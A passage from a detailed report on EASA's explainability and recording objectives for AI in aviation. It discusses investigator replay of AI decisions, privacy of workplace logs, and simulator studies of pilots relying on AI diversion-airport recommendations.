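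Developers can remove impossible cells, such as an airliner cruising at walking pace, but they must justify each removal. The method covers only the quantities someone thought to include. A flight plan containing two waypoints with the same code might fall in a well-filled cell, and the method would not reveal the problem unless someone had made duplicate codes a dimension.

EASA treats learning assurance as a precondition for explanation, partly because an explanation does not show how often a system is right. A poorly trained model could give a clear reason for every bad turn it proposed. A system also cannot warn a controller that it has left its ODD unless someone has defined that ODD, and it cannot describe the assumptions behind its training unless the developers wrote them down. Explanations help find errors that testing missed, but they do not replace testing.

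### What the objectives require

Issue 02 has 19 explainability objectives, EXP-01 to EXP-19. The first nine mainly concern engineers, authorities and investigators, and include requirements for what the system must record. The other ten concern the end user (the pilot or controller). These ten matter mostly from Level 1B upwards, where the system helps someone decide. For a Level 1A system, which only presents information, EASA relies on existing guidance for interface design.

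| Attribute | Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Need for an explanation | EXP-10 | Work out, for each output that matters to a task, what the user needs explained |
| Understandability | EXP-11 | Present the explanation clearly and without ambiguity |
| Relevance | EXP-12 | Choose content that lets the user judge whether the decision or action is appropriate |
| Level of abstraction | EXP-13 | Suit the detail to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and trust in the system |
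| Level of abstraction | EXP-14 | Let users adjust the detail, if the system allows customising |
| Timeliness | EXP-15 | Decide when the explanation appears, given how urgent the situation is |
| Timeliness | EXP-16 | Let users ask for an explanation, or for more of it |
| Validity | EXP-17 | Make sure that the explanation of each output is valid |
| Handling of warnings | EXP-18 | Train users to respond when monitoring shows low confidence or conditions outside the ODD |
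| Handling of warnings | EXP-19 | Warn users of unsafe operating conditions early enough for them to act |

An explanation can be clear without being relevant. "Turn right for traffic" is easy to understand, but the controller already knows about the traffic and may need to know why a right turn is better than a left one. EXP-12 sets a more demanding standard than clarity, because the user must be able to judge the proposal using the explanation.

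An explanation's level of abstraction is how much of the system's workings it shows. A controller might want "the climb conflicts with a third aircraft", while an engineer wants the projected tracks and the distance between them. The right level depends on more than expertise, since an experienced controller may want less detail during a busy period and more during a quiet one. If users can adjust the detail, two controllers might see different explanations of the same turn. An investigator then has to know which version was on the screen and whether the controller asked for more.

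The last two objectives cover more than the reasons for a single output. If a system warns that the weather is outside its ODD, the crew need to know whether to discard its advice, check it more carefully or switch the system off. Without a procedure, the warning only gives a busy crew another decision to make.

### Six suggested contents

EASA's guidance is most helpful on relevance. Its anticipated means of compliance for EXP-12 list six kinds of information that an explanation might contain. The invented examples below concern a system that advises the crew of an airliner with a sick passenger to divert to airport B, although airport A is closer.

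| Suggested content | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal | The system is looking for the shortest time to hospital treatment, not the shortest flight |
| Training assumptions and context | The developers trained it on diversions by twin-engine jets within Europe |
| Way of reasoning | It ranks airports mainly by flight time, ambulance time and landing conditions |
| Contextual elements | It has taken account of a thunderstorm near airport A |
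| Trade-offs | It accepts six more minutes in the air to save fifteen on the road |
| Data sources | The weather comes from the airport's 14:20 report and the ambulance time from the airline's database |

Two of the six items, the training assumptions and the usual way of reasoning, hardly change between flights, so the crew can learn them beforehand from a manual or in a simulator. The contextual elements, trade-offs and data sources are specific to this diversion, so the system has to provide them at the time. The goal may fall into either group, depending on whether the crew can change it.

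The list covers part of what an auditable explanation needs. It includes training assumptions, but the more troublesome assumption here might be that an ambulance is available, which is unrelated to training. It also includes data sources, but the source is only part of data provenance. If the ambulance time is an average that someone calculated two years ago, a reader can't learn that from the database's name.

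The list omits excluded options. The trade-off comes closest to including one, because six extra minutes in the air implies a nearer airport. But it doesn't name airport A, and it doesn't indicate that there was an airport C, which the system may have dropped because its database wrongly showed the runway as closed. The crew might have known that the runway had reopened. To judge whether B is appropriate, which is the purpose of EXP-12, they need to know at least the serious alternatives and why the system dropped each one.

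EASA's guidance should address rejected options, even though its list is a set of suggestions that developers can add to. There are good reasons to limit how many options an explanation shows. A long display of rejected airports could make the one that matters hard to find, and controllers can also see many of the alternatives on their own screens.

The guidance for pilots' AI assistants does not mention options, but some developers already include them. FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of the ten finalists in an EASA competition in September 2026. According to Ryan, it helps crews compare options and identify uncertainty, and the company says that the crew can trace its reasoning. The system is named after a decision method that many airline pilots learn, which begins with facts, options, and risks and benefits.

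### Validity has no method attached

EXP-17, the objective closest to faithfulness, requires the explanation to be valid for each output. Issue 02 offers no means of compliance for this objective and does not specify how a developer should demonstrate validity or how much error is acceptable.

The gap allows very different tests. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), a paper on a simulator of UK airspace, applies EASA's guidance to AI agents that control simulated air traffic. Under its approach to EXP-17, people assess the agents' planning as they would a trainee controller's. The simulator shows each agent's plans as the flight strips that controllers use.

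This can catch a plan that makes no sense, or an agent that announces one plan and follows another. It is weaker at checking whether an explanation is faithful. For that, a developer would also need replays that leave out the traffic or weather the explanation cites.

The newer drafts may fill both gaps, but EASA's public descriptions of them mention neither excluded options nor a test of validity. The summary of NPA 2025-07 focuses on the link to the AI Act, and the announcement of Proposed Issue 03 focuses on new techniques and more automation. The means of compliance that EASA adopts after answering the comments are the place to look for a change, because a specification that only repeated the word "valid" would give developers no more guidance than they have now.

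### When there is no time to explain

EASA accepts in Issue 02 that a critical moment may leave no room for an explanation. TCAS II advisories already work without one.

The argument carries over to learned systems only in part. Pilots can follow a TCAS advisory without being given a reason because they are supposed to obey it and because its logic has been extensively evaluated. A controller with a veto, however, has to catch the occasional bad proposal. If the system gives no reason and the instruction goes out in eight seconds, the controller can only compare the turn with their own picture of the traffic. They may spot an obvious conflict, but they won't discover that the system has used an old wind forecast. The veto then offers less protection than it appears to, and it is doubtful whether it amounts to the effective oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act describes.

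Urgency also depends partly on how the tool is designed. When two aircraft are six minutes from coming too close, a tool that waits until the last forty seconds to propose a turn creates an emergency. EXP-15 has developers take urgency into account when they time an explanation. They ought also to consider whether an earlier proposal would remove the urgency.

When time is short, a shorter explanation is usually better than none. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, showing people the agent's uncertainty helped them reject bad advice, and a display can show uncertainty with a colour or a single word. "Right turn, wind data old" takes about as long to read as "right turn, traffic ahead" and gives the controller something new to check.

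If a pilot or controller has no time to check the advice, the case for relying on it must rest on evidence gathered before the system entered service. EASA follows similar reasoning for AI tools that approved aviation organisations use internally. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output unchecked, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. On that reasoning, a system whose users cannot check its advice in time needs stronger learning assurance than one whose users can. The explanation should still be recorded when there is no time to read it in the cockpit, because an investigator has months to read it.

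### Criticism of the guidance, and EASA's reply so far

Researchers who have tried to apply the guidance complain mostly about missing methods. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) notes that EASA does not specify tools and processes for meeting its objectives, and says that how to meet them remains an open question. Werner proposes a series of documents that start with how people will use the system and the conditions in which it will operate, break its functions into smaller ones, and derive the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component from these. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* describes producing the evidence of completeness that EASA wants as a significant engineering hurdle when the ODD has many dimensions.

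Techniques for explaining neural networks change quickly, and a rule that named one could oblige developers to keep using it after researchers had found it unreliable. Leaving the method open avoids this, and also lets developers of a small advisory tool submit simpler evidence than developers of an automatic landing system. But two applicants can then meet the same objective with evidence of very different quality, and neither can know beforehand what EASA will accept.

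EASA had anticipated this complaint in Issue 02, where it says it will complete the means of compliance with the help of research, certification projects and industry standards. The main research project it names is MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval). According to EASA's 2026 overview, MLEAP studied whether models generalise to new situations, whether data are complete and representative, and whether algorithms and models are robust. These topics belong to learning assurance, so they answer much of Werner's criticism, but they offer little help to a developer who has to show that the reason on a controller's screen is the system's actual reason for its advice.

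## What must be recorded so that investigators can reconstruct a decision

Without an agreed test of validity, investigators need enough evidence to check a system's stated reasons afterwards. The first nine explainability objectives in EASA's 2024 guidance deal with that evidence and apply at every level of automation. They cover methods for examining a learned model, warnings that it may be unreliable, and the data a recorder must keep.

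EASA mentions no change to these objectives in its announcement of Proposed Issue 03 or its summary of NPA 2025-07. Announcements can omit changes made in a long draft, so a developer should compare the wording before relying on the 2024 text. In its September 2026 overview, EASA suggests that authorities ask how applicants will detect incidents, data drift and unexpected behaviour in service, and what audit access and test evidence the authority will need.

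### Methods for examining the model

Under EXP-01, the developer lists everyone other than the end user who needs explanations, with their roles and expected expertise. Under EXP-02, the developer works out what each group needs. EASA gives three minimum goals: a stronger link between inputs and outputs, detection of any remaining bias, and absence of unintended behaviour. All three concern the model in general, and the objective ties them to development and learning assurance. They only loosely fit the needs of an investigator who wants to know why the system proposed one turn at 14:03. A developer could arguably satisfy EXP-02 without asking any investigator what would help.

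Under EXP-03, the developer documents the methods that will meet these needs. Item-level methods describe the trained model as a whole, and output-level methods describe a single result. For a neural network that finds runways in camera images, an item-level method might search for the images that most strongly activate one part of the network, which could show that this part responds to painted runway numbers. An output-level method might produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influenced one detection. If the map highlights a road beside the runway, the investigator has a possible explanation to examine.

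EASA's examples come from a 2021 project with the company Daedalean, and it calls them illustrative because they suit image networks. A tool that resolves conflicts between aircraft works on tracks and winds instead of pictures. Its developer might use local approximation, another method on EASA's list, which fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. An engineer changes the wind or the closing speed slightly, runs the model again and records how the output changes. An engineer can do this after an incident only if someone has kept both the model and the inputs.

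### Confidence and limits

EXP-04 requires an indication of the system's confidence in its output. The next three objectives require monitoring whether inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), outputs stay within specified performance limits, and confidence stays high enough.

EASA wants the monitor to consider both the range and the distribution of the inputs. An altitude of 39,000 feet and an airspeed of 140 knots are each normal for an airliner, but an airliner with both at once is in serious trouble. A monitor that checks each value separately would miss this. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes deriving the ODD from data with kernels, which are functions that score how close a new case is to known ones. The same representation can then run as a monitor in service and detect when a system is approaching the edge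 of its ODD. Because the method is deterministic, an investigator could recompute a warning, or confirm that there should have been one.

EXP-08 requires developers to record the results of this monitoring, but only in the data kept for routine safety monitoring. EASA's separate list for accident investigation does not name them. A result may also be only a flag that confidence was acceptable. If the threshold was 0.70, confidences of 0.71 and 0.98 would produce the same flag, but an investigator would draw different conclusions from them. It would help investigators if developers recorded the confidence value along with the flag and included both in the accident record.

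### Three purposes of recording

EXP-09 requires a way to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. EASA distinguishes three uses for the data.

| Purpose | Who uses the data | Example | Crash-protected recorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety monitoring in operation | The organisation using the system, such as an airline | Checking how crews use the system | Not required |
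| Continuous safety assessment | The developer or other holder of the approval | Checking whether the inputs have drifted from those assumed in the ODD | Not required |
| Accident or incident investigation | Official safety investigators | Reconstructing the events before an accident | Required on board aircraft |

For the two kinds of monitoring, the data must be enough to detect deviations from expected behaviour and establish when each happened and how serious it was. The data must also show the sequence of inputs and outputs during the deviation and, as far as possible, before it. Analysts must be able to collect the data over long periods and process some of it automatically, because drift, for example, may be visible only across many flights. If slow turboprops made up a tenth of the training traffic and now make up a third, every flight may be within range even though the mix has changed.

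A poor turn that broke no limit might not count as a "deviation", and a system that saved data only around deviations would then keep nothing about it. EASA's start and stop logic largely avoids this problem, since recording should begin automatically by the time the system starts operating and continue for as long as it operates. EASA adds that a dedicated recording system is often preferable to recording within the AI system. A separate recorder can also keep running if the AI software crashes.

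The record must let investigators accurately reconstruct how the system operated before the event, including any unexpected behaviour that helps explain the event. The memory must hold data for long periods without power. On an aircraft, it must also survive a crash, and investigators need help finding it and tools to read it if it is damaged. A controller's tool runs on the ground, where the greater danger is probably that someone overwrites the data before anyone asks for them.

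### Recording what the person did

The accident record must also show when communication or cooperation between the system and the user was degraded. EASA accepts that this may require recording voice communications or the user's actions at the workstation, for example in images.

For a controller with a veto, these data matter a great deal, because the log of an unused veto is empty. Suppose the system proposes a turn at 14:03:07 and sends it eight seconds later. A useful record would contain:

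- the exact text on that controller's screen, including the level of detail the controller had selected
- whether another window covered the proposal
- any keys the controller pressed
- the controller's radio and telephone calls
- the time at which the veto expired

If the controller was talking to another aircraft for six of the eight seconds, the investigator has good reason to doubt that the veto was a real safeguard. If the controller opened the details and then did nothing, the controller is more likely to have agreed. Neither record proves what the controller thought, so the investigator still has to ask the controller.

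### Inputs and outputs, but not the path between them

EASA asks for a record of the inputs and outputs in chronological order and of the interaction with the user, but not of the steps the system took to get from inputs to outputs. For example, an investigator can read in the record that two aircraft were converging and that the system proposed a right turn, but has to work out by later analysis that the system rejected a climb and how it scored that option.

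It is reasonable not to record a neural network's internal values. There may be millions of them for a single output, and they mean little without the model that produced them. If the model and its inputs survive, an engineer can compute the values again. Crash-protected memory is also limited, and storing these values might leave less room for voice recordings or screen images, which nobody can recreate.

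The argument is much weaker for the software around the network. A conflict-resolution tool might have one component that tracks aircraft, another that proposes turns and climbs, a learned model that scores them, and a filter that removes forbidden ones. EASA's wording concerns the inputs and outputs of the AI-based system, so a developer could record only what enters the first component and what leaves the last. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) defines an activity log more broadly, to include the inputs and outputs of each component, including filters and the code that interprets a model's output. With such a log, the investigator could see that the tool generated the climb, the model scored it highly, and the filter removed it.

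Recording the excluded options need not take much storage. A tool that gives five scores to each of forty manoeuvres produces 200 numbers, which take up less than two kilobytes per recommendation. Developers of tools that compare explicit options therefore have little excuse for leaving the excluded ones to be reconstructed later.

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues for recording structured notes on an agent's reasoning as it works. The paper observes that a person working alongside an AI assistant serves as an informal audit trail, which is lost when the agent works alone. It also argues that reasoning reconstructed later from ordinary logs is fragile and hard to compare between runs. This is a good argument for recording reasons at the time, but the agent's notes are themselves an output, and investigators have to test them like any other explanation.

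### How replay works

Replay is the usual way to recover a path that nobody recorded. For the twenty-degree turn, it would go roughly like this:

1. The investigator copies the records and computes a digital fingerprint of each file, so that anyone can later detect a change.
2. Engineers identify the model, software and settings in use at 14:03:07, and install them on the same type of computer.
3. They restore the system's internal state from shortly before the event, or start the replay several minutes early so that the state can build up again.
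4. They feed in the recorded inputs in the original order and with the original delays. Where the system asked another service for data, such as a weather database, they supply the recorded answer.
5. They compare the new output with the recorded one.
6. If the two match, they examine the intermediate values, including any options the system rejected. They can then change one input at a time and see whether the advice changes.

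| What the replay needs | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | A retrained model may give different advice, or the same advice for another reason |
| Configuration | A minimum separation of three miles instead of five changes which turns the tool can propose |
| Complete inputs | A weather file downloaded again may contain later corrections |
| Internal state | A tracker that smooths the past minute of radar reports will place aircraft differently if it starts empty |
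| Random seeds, the numbers that start a random sequence | A planner that samples possible turns at random may try different ones |
| Timing | A planner with a two-second limit may try more turns on a less busy computer |

The type of computer matters because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect the result. With four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, which brings the rounded total to 1,001. Processors that divide the work differently may add the same numbers in a different order. The effect is usually tiny, but it can change whether the system advises a turn or a climb when their scores are almost equal.

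General-purpose tools for replaying AI agents already exist. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes one that seals the record of a run and can replay it using recorded results instead of live services. If the replay diverges from the record, it stops with an error. This suits an audit because a replay that continued after a mismatch would look complete but describe events that never happened. The tool is not an aviation product, and its developers have not yet re-evaluated its newer replay functions in their earlier experimental setup.

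### Where replay fails

A mismatch alone does not show what differs. The record may lack an input, the engineers may have the wrong version of the system, or the system may give different outputs for the same input, as language models can.

Engineers can also get a match from the wrong version of the model, because several versions might produce an output as coarse as "Turn right twenty degrees." If the confidence score also matches to four decimal places, that is much better evidence that they have the right version. This is another reason to record confidence as a number.

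*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) lists among the open research problems proof of the model's version and chain of custody (a documented history of who held the evidence) for AI files that can change. A version number in a log is only a label. A fingerprint that the recorder computes from the loaded model is harder to get wrong, but it helps only if someone has kept the matching file. EXP-09 covers operational data and does not mention keeping a runnable copy of the model. In the UK flight-planning case, the replay that corrected the official account needed software from six years earlier, so a copy kept for only one year would not have helped.

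Limited access to the model can also hinder an investigation. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish white-box, grey-box and black-box access, and show that the level of access determines what an investigator can collect and preserve. If a supplier runs the model on its own servers and only lets investigators send it questions, they cannot inspect its intermediate values or be sure that it is still the model that gave the advice. An airline or air traffic provider should settle investigators' access in its contract with the supplier, before any accident occurs.

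If engineers replay a decision with a changed input and the system gives different advice, the recordings after that moment no longer fit. Suppose they alter the wind and the system now proposes a climb. The later radar tracks still show an aircraft turning right, so the engineers have to simulate the rest of the flight, using assumptions about how the pilots and the other aircraft would have behaved. A replay can therefore support a claim about what the system would have advised next, but it is much weaker evidence that the climb would have prevented the accident.

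Investigators cannot rerun a controller's decision under the original conditions. They can show the same screen to other controllers, but those controllers know they are taking part in a test.

### What flight recorders can teach

Aviation has long recorded information for investigators. A flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, speed and control positions, and a cockpit voice recorder stores speech and other sounds. ICAO's Annex 6 covers which aircraft must carry these recorders, and Annex 13 sets international standards for the investigations that use them.

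Flight recorders leave much of the explanation to later analysis. The data might show that the nose rose and the speed fell, and an engineer uses aerodynamics to work out why. This is still possible twenty years later because the laws of aerodynamics don't change, but a learned model may be replaced within months. An AI recorder that kept only measurements would therefore fail to preserve the model, which investigators also need to explain the advice.

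Old recorders show that investigators also need a document explaining how to decode the saved data. These recorders store raw numbers, and a value of 2,048 might stand for a heading of 180 degrees or something else, depending on the decoding document. EASA's *Installation and maintenance of recorders* (2019) proposed changes to improve the availability and quality of recorded data. A later EASA reply, published by Ireland's accident investigation unit (AAIU, 2025), refers to difficulties that investigators had with raw flight data. EASA said that its amended guidance ensures that operators have adequate decoding documents for future certifications, but that it had not considered it proportionate to require changes to recorder installations it had already certified.

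The AI guidance calls for the tools and documents needed to convert the data into a readable form. These are more important for a learned model, because its inputs may be several hundred rescaled, unlabelled numbers. The Irish case suggests that developers should supply these documents at approval, since regulators may be reluctant to demand them later.

### Blame and privacy

A record detailed enough to show whether a controller had time to read a proposal also shows how quickly that controller works and how often they ignore advice. An employer could use it to rank staff, and a prosecutor to build a case. Controllers who expect this might veto more proposals than they think necessary, or accept doubtful ones to avoid standing out. The record would then be less useful for safety and unfair to them. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction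 of AI* reports that professionals surveyed by EASA named data protection, privacy and liability among the risks of AI.

The main legal reply is that safety investigations exist to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. Annex 13 states this principle, and EASA limits its investigation requirements to official inquiries of this kind. Annex 13 and the EU's Regulation 996/2010 also restrict the use of cockpit voice recordings, witness statements and air traffic control recordings for other purposes. A court or other competent authority may still order disclosure if it finds that the benefits outweigh the harm to the current and future investigations.

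Regulation 376/2014 adds protection for people who report safety problems. *The European Aviation Safety Programme* (European Commission, 2022) presents the regulation's adoption as part of a move towards more proactive, evidence-based safety work. Under the regulation, employers may not penalise staff on the basis of such reports, except in cases of wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. But these rules centre on what people report, and an automatic log of every keystroke is a different kind of evidence.

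These protections fit an AI record imperfectly. EU law restricts flight data less than cockpit voice recordings, and allows flight data to be used for airworthiness and maintenance. A single AI file could contain both a log of a pilot's key presses, which resembles flight data, and a spoken exchange with the AI assistant, which resembles a voice recording. The people recorded need to know in advance which rules apply.

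Routine monitoring is a bigger concern than accident investigation because it happens every day and the employer often does it. EASA's *Regular update of the air operations rules* proposes to strengthen flight data monitoring programmes, in which airlines analyse data from ordinary flights. EASA's AI guidance lets one recording system serve more than one purpose, which saves money but makes it easier for managers to access data about individuals. Wireless transmission would create more copies on the ground, and EASA's *Quick Recovery of Flight Recorder Data (wireless transmission)* includes a separate study of the legal aspects.

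Limiting who can see each type of record is a better way to protect staff than recording less, which would also deprive them of evidence in their favour, such as proof that the proposal was hidden behind another window. The airline or air traffic provider could receive trends without names, and the developer could receive the model's inputs and outputs. Voice recordings and screen images could stay encrypted until an official investigation needs them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when an investigation needs longer, which would also limit how long the most personal data exist. The default period has to be long enough for someone to notice that an incident occurred, and a poor recommendation that caused no accident may go unnoticed for months.

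## Experiments with pilots choosing a diversion airport

A recording can show that a pilot opened an explanation, but to find out how explanations affect pilots' decisions, researchers have run simulated emergencies. Several teams have used the same task, choosing a diversion airport. The crew must make this choice when a flight can't reach its planned destination because of a technical failure, a sick passenger or a closed airport.

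A pilot choosing a diversion airport may have to weigh runway safety and distance against access to a hospital or aircraft repairs. In *Resilience Through Appropriation*, Zhang, Storath and colleagues interviewed eight pilots, who mentioned weather, distance, fuel and runway size, but also available parking stands, the political situation and onward transport for passengers. One pilot wanted to know whether the airport's fire service could lay a foam carpet for an aircraft whose landing gear would not come down.

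These aims can conflict. On Hapag-Lloyd Flight 3378 from Crete to Hanover, the landing gear did not fully retract after takeoff, so the aircraft burned more fuel than planned. The captain passed up nearby Zagreb and tried to reach Vienna, probably because Vienna suited the airline better. The fuel ran out, and the aircraft crash-landed short of the runway. The German Aerospace Center (DLR), which is developing its own diversion tool, says crews short of time or information often choose a nearby or familiar airport when a better one exists.

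In all these studies the pilot approves the choice, so the tools are human-in-the-loop. The results don't show how pilots would behave if they had only a few seconds to veto a diversion.

### NASA's Emergency Landing Planner

The Emergency Landing Planner is NASA software that finds runways an aircraft can reach, even when damaged, and ranks them by risk. An early simulator trial suggested that pilots needed to see that risk. Many preferred a long runway to a shorter one with better weather and wind, and those who made such poor choices tended to crash.

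In *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust*, Ho, Koltai and Johnson (2014) tested three levels of explanation on 12 commercial pilots. At the lowest level, pilots saw each diversion's weather, runway and proposed route, but not the planner's evaluation. The middle level added the chance of landing successfully on the first attempt, such as 34 percent. The highest level added reasons, for example that the crosswind was too strong for a safe landing. Each pilot worked through six scenarios on slides, without a time limit, and in each one rated the diversions for safety and then ranked them.

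Trust, measured by questionnaire, rose with each level, though only the difference between the lowest and highest levels was statistically significant. All 12 pilots preferred the version with reasons. Their confidence in their own choices was high and did not change.

In half of the scenarios, the planner lacked a fact that the pilots had. In one, a passenger needed urgent medical care, but the planner had no data on passengers or medical facilities, so it did not give the best recommendation. The table shows how closely the pilots' rankings matched the planner's, and how closely they matched a consensus ranking that the researchers built by combining all the pilots' rankings. A value of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

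| Rankings compared | No explanation | Chance of success | Chance and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot and planner, with the same information | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Pilot and planner, when the planner lacked a fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Pilot and consensus, when the planner lacked a fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

The increase in the top row suggests that explanations helped, but part of it may have occurred simply because pilots could see the planner's ratings and agree with them. The version without explanations hid those ratings and listed the diversions in random order, so pilots could not have followed the ratings even if they had wanted to.

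The other two rows are more worrying because they show that when the planner lacked a fact and gave its reasons, the pilots' rankings were closer to the planner's and further from the consensus. Ho and colleagues suggest that the reasons may have been too convincing, or that differences between the scenarios could explain the result. The changes were not statistically significant, and each figure comes from only about a dozen rankings. The results justify a larger trial but don't establish that the reasons caused over-trust.

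### Six aircraft at once

NASA later built the planner into the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, a tool for a ground operator who would help aircraft flying with fewer pilots. In *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had 12 airline pilots act as this operator. Each pilot had to divert six aircraft under time pressure in each of six scenarios. The tool recommended one runway per aircraft and, on request, evaluated any other within 200 nautical miles.

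The levels of explanation were much the same as before: a recommendation alone, a recommendation with its chance of success, or both with reasons. The best option had an 80 to 100 percent chance of a successful landing on the first attempt for half of the aircraft, and a 40 to 65 percent chance for the rest. The software logged whether pilots opened the weather report or approach chart behind a recommendation, whether they looked at other airports, and whether they accepted the advice.

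Pilots again trusted the system more when it gave more explanation, and they checked its advice less. They checked the underlying data 62 to 65 percent of the time when they saw only a recommendation, and 28 to 44 percent of the time when they also saw the chance of success, with or without reasons. For the low-risk aircraft, they looked at other airports 74 percent of the time with no explanation, 38 percent with the chance of success and 37 percent with reasons as well. For the high-risk aircraft, the figure stayed between 73 and 78 percent.

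Focusing on the riskier aircraft was a sensible use of limited time, because a pilot with six aircraft to land should worry more about one with a 50 percent chance of success than about one with a 90 percent chance. Without the risk figure, pilots looked for alternatives about equally often for high-risk and low-risk aircraft, which suggests that they couldn't tell which were in trouble. Once pilots had that figure, the written reasons added little. Trust was highest with the reasons, but the pilots' checking hardly changed.

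Acceptance of the advice was high in every condition, between 73 and 95 percent, and did not differ significantly between levels of explanation. The statistical test therefore does not support the claim in the paper's abstract that more transparency also increased acceptance. Pilots rejected significantly more recommendations for the high-risk aircraft.

Sadler and colleagues could not tell from this experiment whether the reduced checking was dangerous. The tool always recommended the airport that its own risk calculation rated best, so pilots who accepted the recommendation without checking it could not miss a better one by that measure.

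### When more trust makes flying less safe

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool gives 990 right recommendations and 10 wrong ones. Adding explanations raises pilots' acceptance of the right ones from 80 to 90 percent and of the wrong ones from 20 to 50 percent.

The explanations lead pilots to accept 99 more good recommendations and 3 more bad ones. If accepting a bad recommendation does more than 33 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the explanations do more harm than good, even though trust and agreement both rise. Such a ratio is plausible because a pilot who rejects good advice will often find another acceptable airport, while one who accepts bad advice may run out of fuel.

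A useful trial must therefore include some bad advice and count how often pilots catch it. The experiment by Mercado and colleagues, described earlier, did this by measuring correct use and correct rejection separately. Trust scores cannot replace these measures, because a pilot who trusts all advice would score highly.

### What pilots asked for

In their interviews, Zhang and colleagues showed the eight pilots two mock-ups. One ranked airports by criteria that the pilot could set. The other pointed out possible problems throughout the flight, such as an approaching storm, but made no recommendation. Five pilots preferred the ranking and two preferred the hints. Five said they would like a combination.

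Seven of the eight pilots would use such a tool only if they could rely on it, and did not want to wonder during an emergency whether it was right. But six said they would double-check it, and five said they would reach their own decision first. Zhang and colleagues reconcile these answers by suggesting that pilots want to fit a tool into their own way of deciding, without making its correctness their main concern. That is plausible, but pilots' expectations are weak evidence of how they will behave. In the NASA logs, pilots checked about half as often when the tool displayed a low risk as when it displayed none.

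The pilots' other requests are close to what an investigator would want. One pilot asked, "Is the data brand-new, or is it half a day old?"

Another wanted a link from each suggestion to the raw data behind it. Both were asking for data provenance, and none of the eight asked how the algorithm worked.

One pilot also described a flight to Hamburg on which he landed at an airport along the route instead of at Hanover, the planned alternate. If half of Hamburg's traffic had also diverted to Hanover, he might have had to circle there until he was low on fuel and had nowhere else to go.

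### A recommendation that left out the traffic

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) used that flight as a test in *Beyond Recommendations*. They put 32 professional pilots, one at a time, in an Airbus A320 simulator with a tablet that listed nearby airports and their weather, runways and other details. A different group of eight pilots used each of the tool's four versions. Three versions had yellow and red highlights marking conditions that an airport barely met or failed to meet. In the versions with recommendations, these highlights served as the explanation.

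| Version | Before the emergency | During the emergency | Time saved after an engine failure, compared with baseline | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No tool | List of airports, without highlights | – | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | No tool | Up to three recommended airports, with highlights | 85 seconds | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | List with highlights | List with highlights suited to the emergency | 99 seconds | 4 of 8 |
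| Both | List with highlights | Up to three recommended airports, with highlights | 119 seconds | 3 of 8 |

Every pilot faced the same three emergencies. After an engine failure on a flight from Geneva to London, the tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, and 30 of the 32 pilots went there. When a passenger had a heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, it recommended Casablanca. The researchers expected pilots to resist this advice, because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. But 31 pilots chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight pilots who had no AI support were among them, so a pilot's agreement with a recommendation does not show that the recommendation influenced the choice.

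In the last scenario, Hamburg closed about an hour before landing. The tool recommended Hanover, which had good weather and good ground connections to Hamburg, but did not account for the other aircraft heading there. Six of the eight pilots who received only recommendations chose Hanover without thinking of the traffic, compared with one of the eight in the baseline group. That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but its size is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The results for the other two versions could be due to chance.

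The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only the information in the table, and had encouraged them to think further. Despite this general warning, six pilots in that group did not think of the traffic. The two who did had both set the recommendations aside to think for themselves.

The trial can't show how much of the over-reliance came from the explanation, because the recommendations and highlights appeared together. The group that saw highlights without recommendations provides some evidence. Berlin was a good alternative, but its slightly wet runway appeared in red. Pilots in this group judged the runway harmless but still found the colour hard to ignore. The baseline group saw the same runway report without the colour and were not much concerned by it. The highlight correctly marked a criterion that was not fully met, but it made a minor problem look important.

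The highlights also could not reveal that traffic was missing, because the table had no traffic column to turn red. A line reading "traffic at Hanover not checked" might have worked better than the general warning, but nobody tested one. An auditable explanation could usefully name the factors a tool used for a particular recommendation and the important ones it left out.

The pilots' own questions support this. Seventeen asked about the assumptions behind the tool's figures, such as whether the flight time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport.

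Recommendations saved less time than one might expect. After the engine failure, pilots decided faster with all three AI versions than with the baseline, but the difference for recommendations alone fell short of significance (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, a difference that also fell just short of significance (p = 0.073). Many pilots with both kinds of support had already picked out Casablanca during normal flight, so the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who first saw the recommendation in the emergency had to check it. In the Hamburg scenario, where there was no hurry, decision times did not differ significantly.

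An airliner normally has two pilots, and the second might have thought of the traffic. All but two of the participants were first officers, and half had made no more than one or two diversions. As in the NASA study, the tool's only kind of error was that it lacked a relevant fact. None of these trials gave pilots a false explanation, such as a statement that a runway was closed when it had reopened, so they offer little evidence on whether pilots would notice one.

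### Showing pilots the alternatives

IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, argues in a joint position with European pilots that an AI system should present only options, "never a fixed outcome", and should make clear how it selected them and how confident it is.
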